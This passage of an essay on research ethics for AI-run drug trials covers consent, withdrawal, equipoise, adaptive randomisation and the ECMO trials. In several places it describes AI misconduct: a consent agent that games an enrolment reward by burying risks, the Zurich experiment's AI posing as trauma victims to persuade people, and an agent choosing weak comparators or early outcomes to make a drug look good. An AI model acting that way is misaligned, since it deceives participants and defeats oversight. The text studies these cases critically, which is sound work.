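The regulation requires researchers, when appropriate, to promise to tell participants about any significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. It does not list the changes that require new consent, but this provision suggests that other changes could be judged by whether a reasonable participant would want to reconsider.

A change that needs a new committee review doesn't always need new consent from participants. In the blood pressure trial, admitting people with kidney disease needs a review but makes no difference to those already enrolled. If a replacement model makes the same decisions and does as well on the safety tests, a notice to participants is probably enough. If it can now prescribe a second drug, or makes more dangerous errors than the old one, the investigator should ask everyone for consent again. She should do the same if the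 sponsor wants to use the doses to study something other than blood pressure, even if the doses are safe.

New findings can require a conversation with participants even when the software hasn't changed. If three of the first 20 people to reach 40 mg faint, the other participants should hear about it before the agent raises their doses.

Asking participants to consent to every change would be a mistake. People often approve what they should refuse, as they did in Yan's experiment, and a participant who receives consent requests every two weeks will soon accept them without reading them. Requests should be rare and explain what has changed, and the old terms should stay in force for each participant until she answers. The sponsor must therefore be able to run the old version for people who decline or don't reply, or have a doctor take over their treatment.

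### Who answers the questions

A chatbot can inform participants better than a form that they barely read. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inform the uninformed*, compared an ordinary online consent form with Rumi, a chatbot that went through the same material section by section and took questions. The 238 participants were joining a survey about social media. Those who used Rumi scored 61% on a comprehension test, against 46% for those who used the form. They also spent nearly eight minutes on consent on average, compared with just over one minute for the form group, so some of the gain may come from slowing people down. A score of 61% would also be worrying in a drug trial.

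The evidence from medical research is about a simpler kind of chatbot. In *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research*, Savage, LoTempio and colleagues (2023) let families with undiagnosed genetic conditions choose between a conversation with staff and a scripted chat that the ethics committee had approved. The chat took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 76 for the conversation. Of the 59 people who took the chat's ten-question quiz, about 96% passed within two attempts, and staff followed up with the two who failed twice. The question people most often got wrong was whether they would benefit personally.

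People in the other group took no quiz, so these results do not show that the chat worked better than the staff. The quiz was also easy. The right answer to the question about risks was that the study might have some, so someone could pass without being able to name one. A drug trial should ask people to describe the main risk in their own words.

Some of the same researchers have since built an open-source system for scripted consent, described in *Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* (King, Barrick and colleagues, 2026). The system can follow only the paths that a committee has approved. It records each step, offers a conversation with staff throughout, and lets people enrol on their own only if they answer all ten questions correctly. The script prevents it from inventing a reassuring answer, but also from answering questions that its designers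 didn't anticipate.

A language model can answer such questions, but someone has to decide which ones it should refuse. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) tested a consent assistant of the same name that looks up its answers in approved material. Some of the test questions were ones it ought to decline because they were misleading, ethically inappropriate or outside its subject. RESPECT refused 97% of these but answered only 69% of 36 legitimate questions. GPT-4, given the whole consent document, answered every legitimate question but refused only 90% of the others. Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers favourably, though it avoided giving exact payment figures even when asked. Giorgi and colleagues did not test it with participants.

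Some randomised evidence on AI-assisted consent comes from medical treatment. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, only five of which used AI in obtaining consent. Patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure better than those who had the usual talk with a doctor. Patients consenting to research must also understand that the study may not be designed to help them. No published trial appears to have measured understanding among people who joined a drug trial with a language model's guidance.

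For now, the safest arrangement is a fixed script for the required information, a language model for factual questions, and a person participants can reach before they sign. That person should also decide whether someone has the capacity to consent, since a confused patient may pass a multiple-choice quiz by luck on the second try. Consent conversations led by staff should be checked too. *Augmenting research consent* points out that researchers leave most consent conversations undocumented. A chatbot can produce a transcript for others to inspect. Giving the same test of understanding to people who consented through staff and people who consented through a chatbot would show which method needs improving.

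### Making a withdrawal take effect

A participant who wants to leave may not use the word "withdraw". She might write "I can't do this any more". The agent has to treat that as a possible withdrawal, stop any experimental changes and alert a person. It should not try to change her mind. It also should not simply cancel her tablets, because stopping some blood pressure drugs suddenly can be dangerous. A doctor should arrange how she comes off the drug or continues it as ordinary care.

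When a participant withdraws from an AI-directed study, her request has to reach every system that acts on her or holds her data. One agent may have scheduled next week's dose, another may send reminders, and a supplier may hold copies of her messages. Before real participants join, the sponsor can test this by enrolling an invented one, withdrawing her, and measuring how long it takes for all messages and dose orders to stop.

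Researchers seldom give participants who withdraw much choice about what happens to their data. All 114 consent forms that Su and colleagues studied included the right to withdraw, but 51 gave no information about what would then happen to the data. In 30, the researchers promised to destroy the data. In 29, they planned to keep using them, and in four they let the participant decide.

Destroying participants' data when they withdraw from a drug trial can endanger other people, even though it seems like the most respectful policy. If patients who faint tend to withdraw and their records are destroyed, the drug will look safer than it is. The FDA therefore requires researchers in the trials it regulates to keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew, so they can't keep a promise to destroy it.

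That argument doesn't extend to training a model that the supplier will use elsewhere. The trial's result doesn't depend on this training, so participants should be able to agree to the trial and refuse the training. Researchers need to tell those who accept that deleting a record keeps it out of the model only if this happens before training. After that, the record's influence remains in the trained weights, and the dependable way to remove it is to retrain without the record. Developers can reduce the retraining by dividing the data among 20 smaller models, so that one withdrawal means retraining only one of them, but a sponsor that has adapted a large commercial model may not have that option. Such a sponsor should log which records went into which version and tell participants the last date on which they can withdraw theirs.

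Some effects of using a participant's data cannot be undone. If the blood pressure agent has used one woman's readings to re-estimate how people respond to the drug, those readings may already have affected someone else's dose.

### If enrolment is the reward

Sponsors want trials to fill quickly, and a consent agent could learn to put that goal ahead of participants' interests. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026) summarises a study in which Rudra, Balke and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for three versions of a consent text for an early cancer drug trial. They used a standard prompt, one requiring strict neutrality, and one requesting subtle encouragement to enrol. The encouraging version emphasised close monitoring and the value of contributing to science, but left out serious risks that the other two included, such as bleeding and disturbed heart rhythm.

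The model did this because the researchers asked it to, but an agent that learns from results wouldn't need to be asked. Suppose it tells half of its visitors about the bleeding risk in the first paragraph and the other half on page four, and 30% of the first group enrol compared with 36% of the second. If the agent is rewarded for the number of people who enrol, it will keep the second version. Every sentence in that version could be accurate, and the agent could arrive at it without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything.

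People may also find a conversational agent easy to trust. Rumi's users trusted the researchers more than people who read the form did, with an average rating of 5.6 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but felt about the same control over their participation. More trust is welcome if the study deserves it, but a recruiter would want it whether or not the study does.

Human recruiters face similar pressure, especially at hospitals that earn a fee for each patient. But a flaw in one agent can affect many more people than a nurse who oversells a study. The ethics committee should refuse any arrangement in which the agent learns from enrolment figures or the supplier earns more when people say yes. Someone outside recruitment should read a sample of the agent's transcripts. If enrolment rises after an update while participants' ability to name the main risks falls, the sponsor should restore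 the previous version.

### When a committee can waive consent

Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can waive consent only if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable information or samples, they could not practicably use them in another form;
4. the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
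5. participants will receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

A trial in which software sets doses would normally not qualify for a waiver of consent under the Common Rule, because it would pose more than minimal risk. The FDA's consent rule, in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2026), has its own exceptions for minimal-risk studies and certain emergencies. A separate Common Rule provision matters more for AI agents that recruit participants. It allows an ethics committee to let researchers search identifiable medical records for eligible patients without those patients' consent, but researchers still need consent to enrol them.

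Two recent AI experiments, neither of them biomedical, show the difference between hiding an experiment and withholding some of its details. In the first, between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a model first inferred the reader's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. According to a draft paper, the AI changed minds at three to six times the human rate.

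The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators made the experiment public, the university issued a formal warning and the researchers decided not to publish. American rules did not govern the study, but it would have had trouble meeting the fourth condition, since people were confiding in invented victims of trauma. The researchers' instructions to the AI model also said that the users had given informed consent. Training a model to refuse unethical research is a weak safeguard if the model can't check whether participants have consented.

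The Zurich researchers could argue that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment. A test of the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, suggests that participants can be told a good deal without spoiling a study. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop in 2025, with approval from an ethics committee and the organisers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones, and they could opt out. One paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew all three, as planned. Reviewing an AI-written paper is much less risky than taking a drug, but the same approach works in blinded drug trials, where patients know they may receive either treatment.

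### Lighter consent in routine care

Some researchers want simpler consent for trials that compare treatments doctors already use. The hardest case for them is SUPPORT, an American trial that enrolled 1,316 extremely premature infants from 2005 to 2009. Too much oxygen can damage their eyes, and too little can damage their brains or kill them. Doctors generally aimed for a blood oxygen saturation of 85% to 95%. The trial's investigators randomly assigned infants to the lower part of that range (85–89%) or the upper part (91–95%), and adjusted the monitors' displays so that staff would not know which range an infant had been assigned.

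In the lower-target group, 19.9% of infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the upper-target group. Severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the upper. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections found that the consent forms did not disclose the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Leaders of the NIH and many ethicists objected that both targets were accepted care and that nobody had known beforehand that one would lead to more deaths. The office suspended its enforcement action within months, and in 2014 it proposed guidance under which researchers would disclose the risks of standard treatments when a trial changes which of those risks participants face.

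The trial set out to compare rates of death and eye disease, and its planners had thought a difference plausible enough to study. Parents could reasonably expect to hear that, even though the defenders were right that the researchers couldn't have predicted the result. Likewise, people in an AI-directed trial of two accepted doses need to know that an algorithm will choose between the doses and that one may turn out to be worse, not just that doctors use both.

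Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and Tom Beauchamp argued in 2014 that some comparisons of accepted treatments could proceed with a brief explanation and verbal agreement, or in some cases with public notice alone. Long forms take time that busy clinics don't have, and they can keep out the people the results are meant to help. Critics reply that patients may care a great deal about who chooses their treatment, and that the SUPPORT trial shows how much two accepted treatments can differ.

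Both sides can cite a trial in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in under three months. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

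The study was a plausible candidate for lighter consent because it took place in routine care and clinicians could ignore the AI. The team still obtained written consent from clinicians and patients, and told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians during consultations. Written consent was practicable even though the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, because research assistants obtained it beforehand. The larger gap in consent was among clinicians, with 570 patient visits involving clinicians who had not consented, amid shift changes and other routine pressures.

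The trial was too small to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Detecting them would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and placing research assistants in every waiting room for a trial that large might cost more than the study's budget would allow. A short verbal consent process would be defensible in that case because a clinician still makes each decision and the patient can ask her about it, but it would be much harder to defend if the software treated patients directly.

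### A model disclosure

The blood pressure trial calls for full consent. The part of the form about the AI could read as follows, with details of compensation, confidentiality and other matters elsewhere:

> An AI program will choose your dose, and a doctor will not check each change first. We are doing this study to find out how well the program works, and it may not help you. You will start on 10 mg a day. Every two weeks, the program can raise or lower your dose by 10 mg. Your dose could reach 40 mg by week 6, but it will never go higher. If you faint or your blood pressure is very low, the program can cut it by more than 10 mg or stop the drug. The program can make mistakes. Too much of the drug could make you faint, and there may be risks we don't know about. You can call the study doctor day or night, and she can overrule the program. The chat assistant is also AI. It can explain the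 study, but it can't advise you whether to join. We will tell you about new risks. We will ask you again before the program makes a new kind of decision about you, or before we study a different question. If you don't reply, we will take that as a no. You can leave the study by telling any of us or the chat assistant, and you don't need a reason. The doctor will help you stop the drug safely or get ordinary care. We have to keep the readings we already have, and the program may already have used them to choose other people's doses. We will not use them to train AI for other purposes unless you sign separately for that.

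## Judging equipoise and assigning treatments when an algorithm has a favourite

Clinical equipoise, the disagreement among experts that lets investigators assign treatments at random, is harder to judge when a forecasting model predicts before anyone enrols that one treatment will do better. Suppose a hospital wants to compare two drugs for a dangerous lung infection, and its clinicians disagree about which is better. A model with a good record of predicting trial results estimates an 80% chance that drug A is better than drug B. The ethics committee has to decide whether half the patients may still receive B.

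An algorithm's forecast that one treatment will work better might end equipoise, count as one more expert's opinion, or be a claim that needs its own trial. Ethicists would disagree about which of these is right because they disagree about whose uncertainty matters.

### The doctor's uncertainty and the profession's

Charles Fried, the law professor who brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974, used it to mean the individual doctor's uncertainty. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, quotes his view that a doctor owes "unqualified fidelity" to each patient's health. On this view, she may assign treatments at random only if she has weighed the harms and benefits of both by their probabilities and found neither better.

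On Fried's view, a doctor who trusts the model might have to prescribe A, but to decide she needs a forecast of the size of the difference as well as the 80%. If A would be better by one percentage point and B, in the less likely case, by ten, then B has the higher expected benefit (0.2 × 10 = 2 points, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Once she has both forecasts, she will hardly ever find an exact tie, so a hospital with a trusted model could run almost no trials.

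This weakness is older than AI. London argues that Fried's rule seldom lets a trial start and would stop most trials at the first sign of a difference. The trials it permits are the least useful, because they compare treatments that doctors already have good reason to think equal.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called Fried's kind of balance "theoretical equipoise". He observed that the first pair of patients contributes as much to a trial's statistics as the last, so a doctor who must stop when the evidence favours either treatment at all must stop after the first pair. Under his alternative, clinical equipoise, an investigator may strongly prefer treatment A as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer treatment B. The trial must also be able to settle their dispute.

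For Freedman, then, the forecast matters only if it changes clinicians' minds. He gave no ethical weight to a preference unless it rested on evidence "publicly presented and convincing to the clinical community". He wrote that doctors earn their licences by mastering validated knowledge, not by showing a "superior capacity for guessing". The model complicates this argument because a good forecasting record shows exactly that capacity. Nobody records how often a doctor's hunches prove right, but a developer can publish every forecast and its outcome, and some clinicians who favour B may reasonably change their minds after seeing that record. If clinicians see it and remain divided, Freedman's condition still holds.

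He also thought that an investigator with a decided preference based on more than a hunch might have a duty to disclose it. By the same reasoning, the consent form for the lung infection trial should mention the forecast and the disagreement among doctors about the drugs.

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer tried to keep both kinds of uncertainty in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003). An ethics committee would apply Freedman's test to the trial, and each doctor would then consider her own patient. In a later version that London discusses, the doctor must refuse to enrol a patient only if she thinks enrolment is medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince her colleagues. Her trust in a model would seldom meet that standard. London replies that if doctors who favour drug A and doctors who favour drug B each consider the other drug irresponsible, none of them could enrol anybody,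 yet patients would still receive A or B depending on which doctor they saw.

### Replacing equipoise, or giving it a new basis

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody would drop the equipoise requirement. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), they argue that it treats two separate principles as one. The first is that a trial should start from a null hypothesis, meaning that nobody yet knows the answer to a question worth asking, and the second is that no participant should receive a treatment known to be inferior. The first is uncontroversial, but the second doesn't follow from it. Researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant beats a placebo, even though doctors have older drugs that do.

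Miller and Brody also think that equipoise misdescribes medicine. They argue that a doctor who tosses a coin and doesn't know which drug she is handing over is not giving personal care, and that calling this care reduces her to a "medication-dispensing machine". They see research as serving future patients, within constraints that prevent the exploitation of present ones. These constraints are essentially the seven requirements of Emanuel and colleagues.

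A committee that followed Miller and Brody would ask whether the answer is still unknown, as it is at 80%, rather than whether the forecast had ended equipoise. It would also ask whether the likely loss to patients who receive B is small enough to ask informed people to accept. Even a 95% forecast might not rule out a trial of a hay fever drug, but an 80% forecast might rule out a trial for a deadly lung infection if A could save many more lives.

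The difficulty is deciding how much loss is too much. Miller and Brody insist that scientific value cannot justify an otherwise unacceptable risk, but they would decide what counts as "unacceptable" by studying each trial closely. This flexibility helps careful committees but also sponsors who want a particular answer.

London offers a firmer limit. He agrees that a doctor's duty to her patient is the wrong basis, since economists and psychologists also run trials. But he keeps equipoise and bases it on respect for participants as the equals of everyone the research will benefit. If illness threatens a person's basic ability to plan and live her life, each treatment she might receive must be one that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for her. Baldness and mild hay fever don't threaten that ability, so a placebo can be acceptable in trials for them even though treatments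 exist.

The committee can apply this test to individuals as well as to the whole trial. Clinicians may disagree about which treatment is better for most people with the lung infection but agree that B would harm those with damaged kidneys. Those patients should not enter the random draw, whatever the model predicts for the average patient.

London notes that researchers can ask representatives of each camp about each participant, or build decision models of the experts, as the statistician Joseph Kadane described in 1996. Using software to stand in for expert opinion therefore has a precedent. But Kadane's models represented experts with different views, and a forecasting model supplies only one view, even if 40 hospitals install it. Clinicians who all consult the same model may also come to prefer the treatment it predicts will do better, which could end their disagreement without any new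 evidence. To detect this, the committee should ask clinicians for their judgment before and after they see the forecast, and for their reasons if it changes.

London's test gives the clearest answer for a dangerous illness. If a reasonable minority of informed clinicians would still choose B for a particular patient, the trial may include her. If no informed clinician would recommend B after seeing the forecast and the evidence behind it, the trial should not start, even if they changed their minds because of the model. The answer therefore depends on how much informed clinicians ought to trust the forecast.

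### What a good forecasting record proves

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Even if the model has made 50 forecasts at that level and 40 came true, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, because 50 cases are too few to narrow it further.

The committee also needs to know which trials the 50 forecasts covered. If 45 of them compared cancer drugs, the record gives little evidence of how well the model forecasts trials for lung infections. The model could also share EmulatRx's weaknesses. Its training data may have included the published results it later predicted, and hospital records can skew its forecasts if doctors gave one drug mostly to sicker patients. In the *Discussion Guide and Transcript* from PRIM&R, an organisation for people who work in research ethics, London calls such confounding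 a critical concern for AI trained on real-world data.

One way to test a model's forecasts is to lodge them with someone independent before the trials report, then score them against the results. The lung infection trial can contribute with almost no extra work if the sponsor seals the forecast on the day enrolment opens. But its result can't show whether 80% was the right probability, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts are wrong about one time in five. Judging the model therefore takes many trials, although this one is still needed to compare the drugs.

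### From an urn to Thompson sampling

Instead of deciding once whether a forecast is strong enough to act on, investigators can use response-adaptive randomisation and let the odds follow the results. The simplest version works like an urn:

1. Put one ball for A and one for B in the urn.
2. For each new patient, draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the treatment succeeds, add a ball of the same kind. If it fails, add a ball of the other kind.
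4. Draw again for the next patient.

If the first patient receives A and recovers, the urn holds two A balls and one B, so the second patient has a two-in-three chance of A. If she draws B and dies, the next patient's chance of A rises to three in four. Every assignment is still random, but the odds shift toward whichever treatment is doing better.

Thompson sampling, which many learning algorithms use, is the rule mentioned earlier that matches each treatment's chance of being assigned to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose 6 of the first 10 patients on A recover, and 4 of the first 10 on B. The calculation starts from uniform priors, which treat every recovery rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the trial. After these results, the plausible rates for A follow a Beta(7, 5) distribution, a curve centred a little below 60%, and those for B follow a Beta(5, 7), centred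 a little above 40%. For each new patient, the program draws one rate at random from each curve and assigns the treatment with the higher draw.

The chance that A's draw is higher has an exact value. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, it is the sum, for k from 0 to 6, of

C(k + 4, 4) × C(17 − k, 6) ÷ C(22, 11)

which comes to 566,160 ÷ 705,432, or 0.803. About four in five of the next patients would therefore receive A. If the next patient on A recovers, the figure rises to 0.85, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.74.

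A lead of 6 to 4 is very weak evidence. If both drugs cured half of all patients, two groups of ten would differ by at least two recoveries about half the time. If B cured 50% of patients and A only 40%, A would still be ahead after the first 20 patients about one time in four.

The model's forecast of an 80% chance that A is better is about as strong as the evidence from a 20-patient trial whose results split 6 to 4. Few clinicians would change their practice because of a trial that small.

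### Three trials of heart-lung support for newborns

The best-known test of adaptive assignment involved newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, so the lungs can rest. By 1985 several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of babies treated with ECMO survived, in groups where doctors expected at least 80% to die without it. None of these reports had a comparison group treated at the same time.

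*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports a randomised trial at the University of Michigan. The team was reluctant to withhold ECMO, a potentially lifesaving treatment, from every second baby, so it drew treatments from an urn that began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, mainly a ventilator and drugs. The first baby drew ECMO and survived, so the team added an ECMO ball. The second drew conventional treatment and died, so the team added another, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and survived. The team had planned to stop randomising once it had added ten balls of one kind, and it then gave ECMO to two more babies. All 11 babies on ECMO left hospital alive, and the one on conventional treatment died.

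Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves" that ECMO improves survival. Their calculation assumed that about 90% of such babies would have died on conventional treatment, but only one baby in the trial received it, which was hardly enough to test the assumption. Critics pointed out that this baby had been the most severely ill in the trial. The journal published the Michigan results alongside a report from another hospital, where all 15 babies with a similar condition survived on a gentler form of ventilation.

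The problem was partly bad luck and partly the design of the urn. If ECMO saved every baby and conventional treatment saved none, this urn had a 36% chance of giving conventional treatment to at most one of the first ten. Starting with three balls of each kind would have reduced that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged afterwards that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

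*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a trial at two Harvard hospitals. Doctors and a statistician there had reviewed the evidence for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) and decided that it did not justify routine use. They had found 13 babies with severe disease in their records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of whom had died. The trial would assign babies evenly between the two treatments until four had died in either group, then give everyone the other treatment.

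The Harvard staff were a good example of clinical equipoise. The neonatologists had never offered ECMO and opposed it, while the surgeons and anaesthesiologists had used it for another condition and favoured it, according to slides hosted by NIH. Fried's rule would have barred most of them from taking part because each group had a view, but under Freedman's rule their disagreement was the reason to hold a trial.

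In the first stage, all nine babies on ECMO survived, as did six of the ten on conventional treatment. Random assignment stopped after the fourth death in that group. In the second stage, 20 more babies received ECMO and 19 survived. The team had planned the trial using the 80% death rate that the records suggested for conventional treatment. At that rate, four deaths would be expected among about five babies, but the actual rate was 40%.

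In a comment published with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence for ECMO was already ample and that assigning babies to anything else had been unethical. He thought the Michigan babies had been sicker, which would explain the difference in death rates. But Ware had already reported that the two trials' entry criteria were virtually equivalent. If Ware was right, doctors' confidence in ECMO had rested partly on an outdated estimate of how many babies would die without it.

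In both trials, the investigators also asked for consent only after assignment, and only from parents whose babies were to receive ECMO. They wanted to spare parents the distress of hearing about a treatment their child might not get. But the other parents did not know that their children were in an experiment, so they couldn't object to it.

Doctors continued to dispute the value of ECMO, and it took a much larger trial to answer them. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports on 185 babies enrolled from 1993 to 1995. The trial assigned 93 to a specialist centre for ECMO and 92 to conventional care. In the ECMO group 30 babies (32%) died, compared with 54 (59%) in the conventional care group. So large a difference would very rarely arise by chance. For every three or four babies assigned to ECMO,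 one more survived than would have with conventional care.

The Michigan team had been right that ECMO saves lives but had greatly overestimated how many. All 11 babies given ECMO in Michigan survived, as did 28 of 29 at Harvard, so few people would have predicted that nearly a third of the British babies assigned to ECMO would die. The British trial also followed the children to age seven and found that ECMO had reduced the combined risk of death or severe disability by about a third. This showed, as the small trials could not, that ECMO was not merely keeping alive children with terrible brain damage. Its value for babies born with a hole in the diaphragm remained unclear.

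If the 92 babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 more would have lived. Nobody can know whether a better Michigan trial would have persuaded British doctors and made the later trial unnecessary. But the Michigan design, which was meant to spare babies the worse treatment, produced so little evidence about that treatment that two more groups of investigators felt obliged to assign babies to it.

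### When the odds should shift

The ethical case for adaptive assignment is that later patients benefit from earlier patients' results. If the results of an ordinary trial favour A after 100 patients, half of the next 100 still receive B. Adaptive assignment shifts the odds towards A, so fewer people receive the treatment that is probably worse, and the investigators do not have to declare a winner too soon.

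Critics argue that a trial violates equipoise if it assigns somebody to B when its own odds favour A. London answers by imagining a community of experts who update their views as results arrive. If Thompson sampling gives A 80% of assignments, that corresponds to a community in which 80% of experts favour A and each patient sees one expert at random. Every patient then receives a treatment that some informed expert would recommend for them.

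This defence is ingenious, but it works only if real experts divide roughly as the odds suggest. After the Harvard trial's first stage, Thompson sampling with uniform priors would still have assigned about one baby in 44 to conventional treatment. If no informed doctor would have chosen that treatment by then, the baby would have received care that fails London's own test. Ware preferred the sudden switch partly because it avoided a long period in which an occasional patient is assigned what looks like the worse treatment. An adaptive trial therefore needs a cut-off at which it drops a treatment completely.

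Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman, who study the ethics of research, object that adaptive assignment reduces a trial's statistical power, leaves it open to drift over time and burdens the patients who enrol early.

Power falls because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. A trial that assigns patients four to one needs about 156 people to match the precision of 100 divided equally. Its advantage is that 19 fewer patients receive B (31 instead of 50). But it needs 56 more patients to reach an answer, and in the meantime doctors outside the trial go on prescribing B. For a rare disease, where most patients are in the trial, the adaptive design may still do less harm. For a common lung infection, a few weeks' delay could easily expose more than 19 people outside the trial to the worse drug.

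Drift is harder to notice. Suppose A and B are equally good, but during the winter 22 of 50 patients recover on A and 18 of 50 on B. Thompson sampling then assigns about four patients to A for every one it assigns to B. In spring the patients are less ill, and 60% recover on either drug (48 of 80 on A and 12 of 20 on B). Over both seasons, 54% recover on A and 43% on B. This 11-point gap is wider than the gap in either season because most of the healthier patients received A. Statisticians can correct for this by comparing patients only with others who enrolled at about the same time, provided enough people are still receiving B.

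The mix of patients did change during the Harvard trial. Fifteen of the 20 babies in the second stage had been born at other hospitals, compared with nine of the 19 in the first, and all four babies who died on conventional treatment had been born elsewhere. This change probably made ECMO look worse than it was, but the investigators could not have counted on that.

The objection that adaptive trials burden early participants is weaker. The first patients have an even chance of getting either treatment, as they would in an ordinary trial, so they are no worse off because later patients benefit. However, someone with a slow disease who understands the design might sensibly wait for others to enroll first, and if everyone did so, the trial would never start.

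Two-treatment trials of common illnesses should therefore usually keep the odds even or nearly even. The case for shifting them is stronger when a trial compares several options and can drop the poor ones early, as in ICECAP, a trial of how long to cool patients after cardiac arrest. Odds of no more than two to one are a reasonable compromise, since they require at most about an eighth more patients than an equal split.

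### When the agent chooses the comparison

An AI agent that favours one treatment and also designs the trial could choose what that treatment is compared with. If the standard drug cures 50% of patients, a placebo 30%, and the new drug is likely to cure 60%, a trial against the placebo needs about 40 people in each group, and a trial against the standard drug needs nearly 400. An agent told to get a clear result quickly would choose the placebo. The trial would be honest in Miller and Brody's sense, because nobody yet knows that the new drug beats a placebo. But in a trial for a serious illness, half of the patients would go without a treatment that works, and doctors would still not know which drug to prescribe.

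A weak version of the standard treatment is harder for a committee to spot than a placebo. The agent might compare A with a dose of B that most doctors stopped using years ago. Experts could disagree about which of those is better and still agree that B at the modern dose is better than either. Freedman's and London's tests both exclude that trial, but only if someone asks the experts about treatments the protocol leaves out. The committee should therefore ask clinicians what they would give the patient if there were no trial.

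The choice of outcome matters just as much. Adaptive assignment needs results quickly, and Bartlett and colleagues thought it suited their trial partly because they usually knew within days whether a baby would live. They counted survival until discharge, and all 11 babies on ECMO survived that long. By the time they published, three of the 11 had died, including a boy who died at 18 months and had been severely disabled by a brain haemorrhage during treatment. The British trial used survival to one year without severe disability. That outcome matters more to families, but it takes so long to measure that it would have been almost useless for adjusting the odds from one baby to the next.

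An agent built to learn fast has the same incentive to prefer early measurements. It might judge a lung drug by oxygen levels on the third day because six-month survival data arrive too late to guide assignment. If a drug raises oxygen levels but damages the heart, the agent will give it to more and more patients. It could also search for an outcome that makes a drug look good after the results come in. If two drugs are equally good and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one outcome will show a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold.

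A designer could also build the agent's 80% forecast into the assignment rule by using it as a prior in Thompson sampling, as if 6 of 10 patients had already recovered on A and 4 of 10 on B. The first real patient would then have an 80% chance of receiving A. If the first ten real patients on each drug showed the opposite, with 4 recovering on A and 6 on B, the rule would only return to even odds. Using earlier evidence this way is legitimate when clinicians accept it, but here it would give the model's forecast the weight of 20 patients in a trial meant to test that forecast.

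For the lung infection trial, a committee could let the agent propose the comparator and the outcome, but a clinician who did not help build the model should approve both before enrolment. Assignment should start at even odds, and the forecast should be sealed and not used in calculating the odds. If the agent later wants to replace the comparator or the outcome, the committee should treat the change as a new study, because the clinicians who disagreed about A and B were never asked about the new comparison.

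## Setting stopping rules for a study that runs at machine speed

Early results may show that a trial should stop early. It may be harming people, or one treatment may be so clearly better that it would be wrong to keep giving patients the other. The trial may also have almost no chance of answering its question, which researchers call futility.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe trials that stopped early for harm, benefit and futility. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat halted dosing after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had enrolled, because the drug was damaging livers. A Brazilian trial of removing clots from stroke patients' brains ended for benefit at its first planned interim analysis, when 174 of 690 patients had completed follow-up. An American trial of tight blood sugar control after a stroke ended for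 futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients, of whom 20.5% recovered well with tight control and 21.6% with standard care.

A trial should need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because nobody has to prove that a drug is dangerous before they stop giving it to volunteers. The protocol in *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, which tested chloroquine and other drugs against COVID-19, followed this principle. A quarter of the way through, the boundary for harm was a difference in serious adverse events of about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), compared with 4.3 times for a difference in benefit.

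Futility rules usually depend on the chance that the trial will still reach a significant result. Ciolino and colleagues put the usual threshold at 10% to 20%. They recommend treating such rules as guidelines, since other outcomes or another trial's results may justify continuing. Whether a trial stops can also depend on which rule is used. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a myeloma trial in which, two-thirds of the way through, one treatment was reducing the rate of progression or death by about 12%. One common rule would have ended the trial for futility at that point, and another would have let it continue.

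### Why repeated looks mislead

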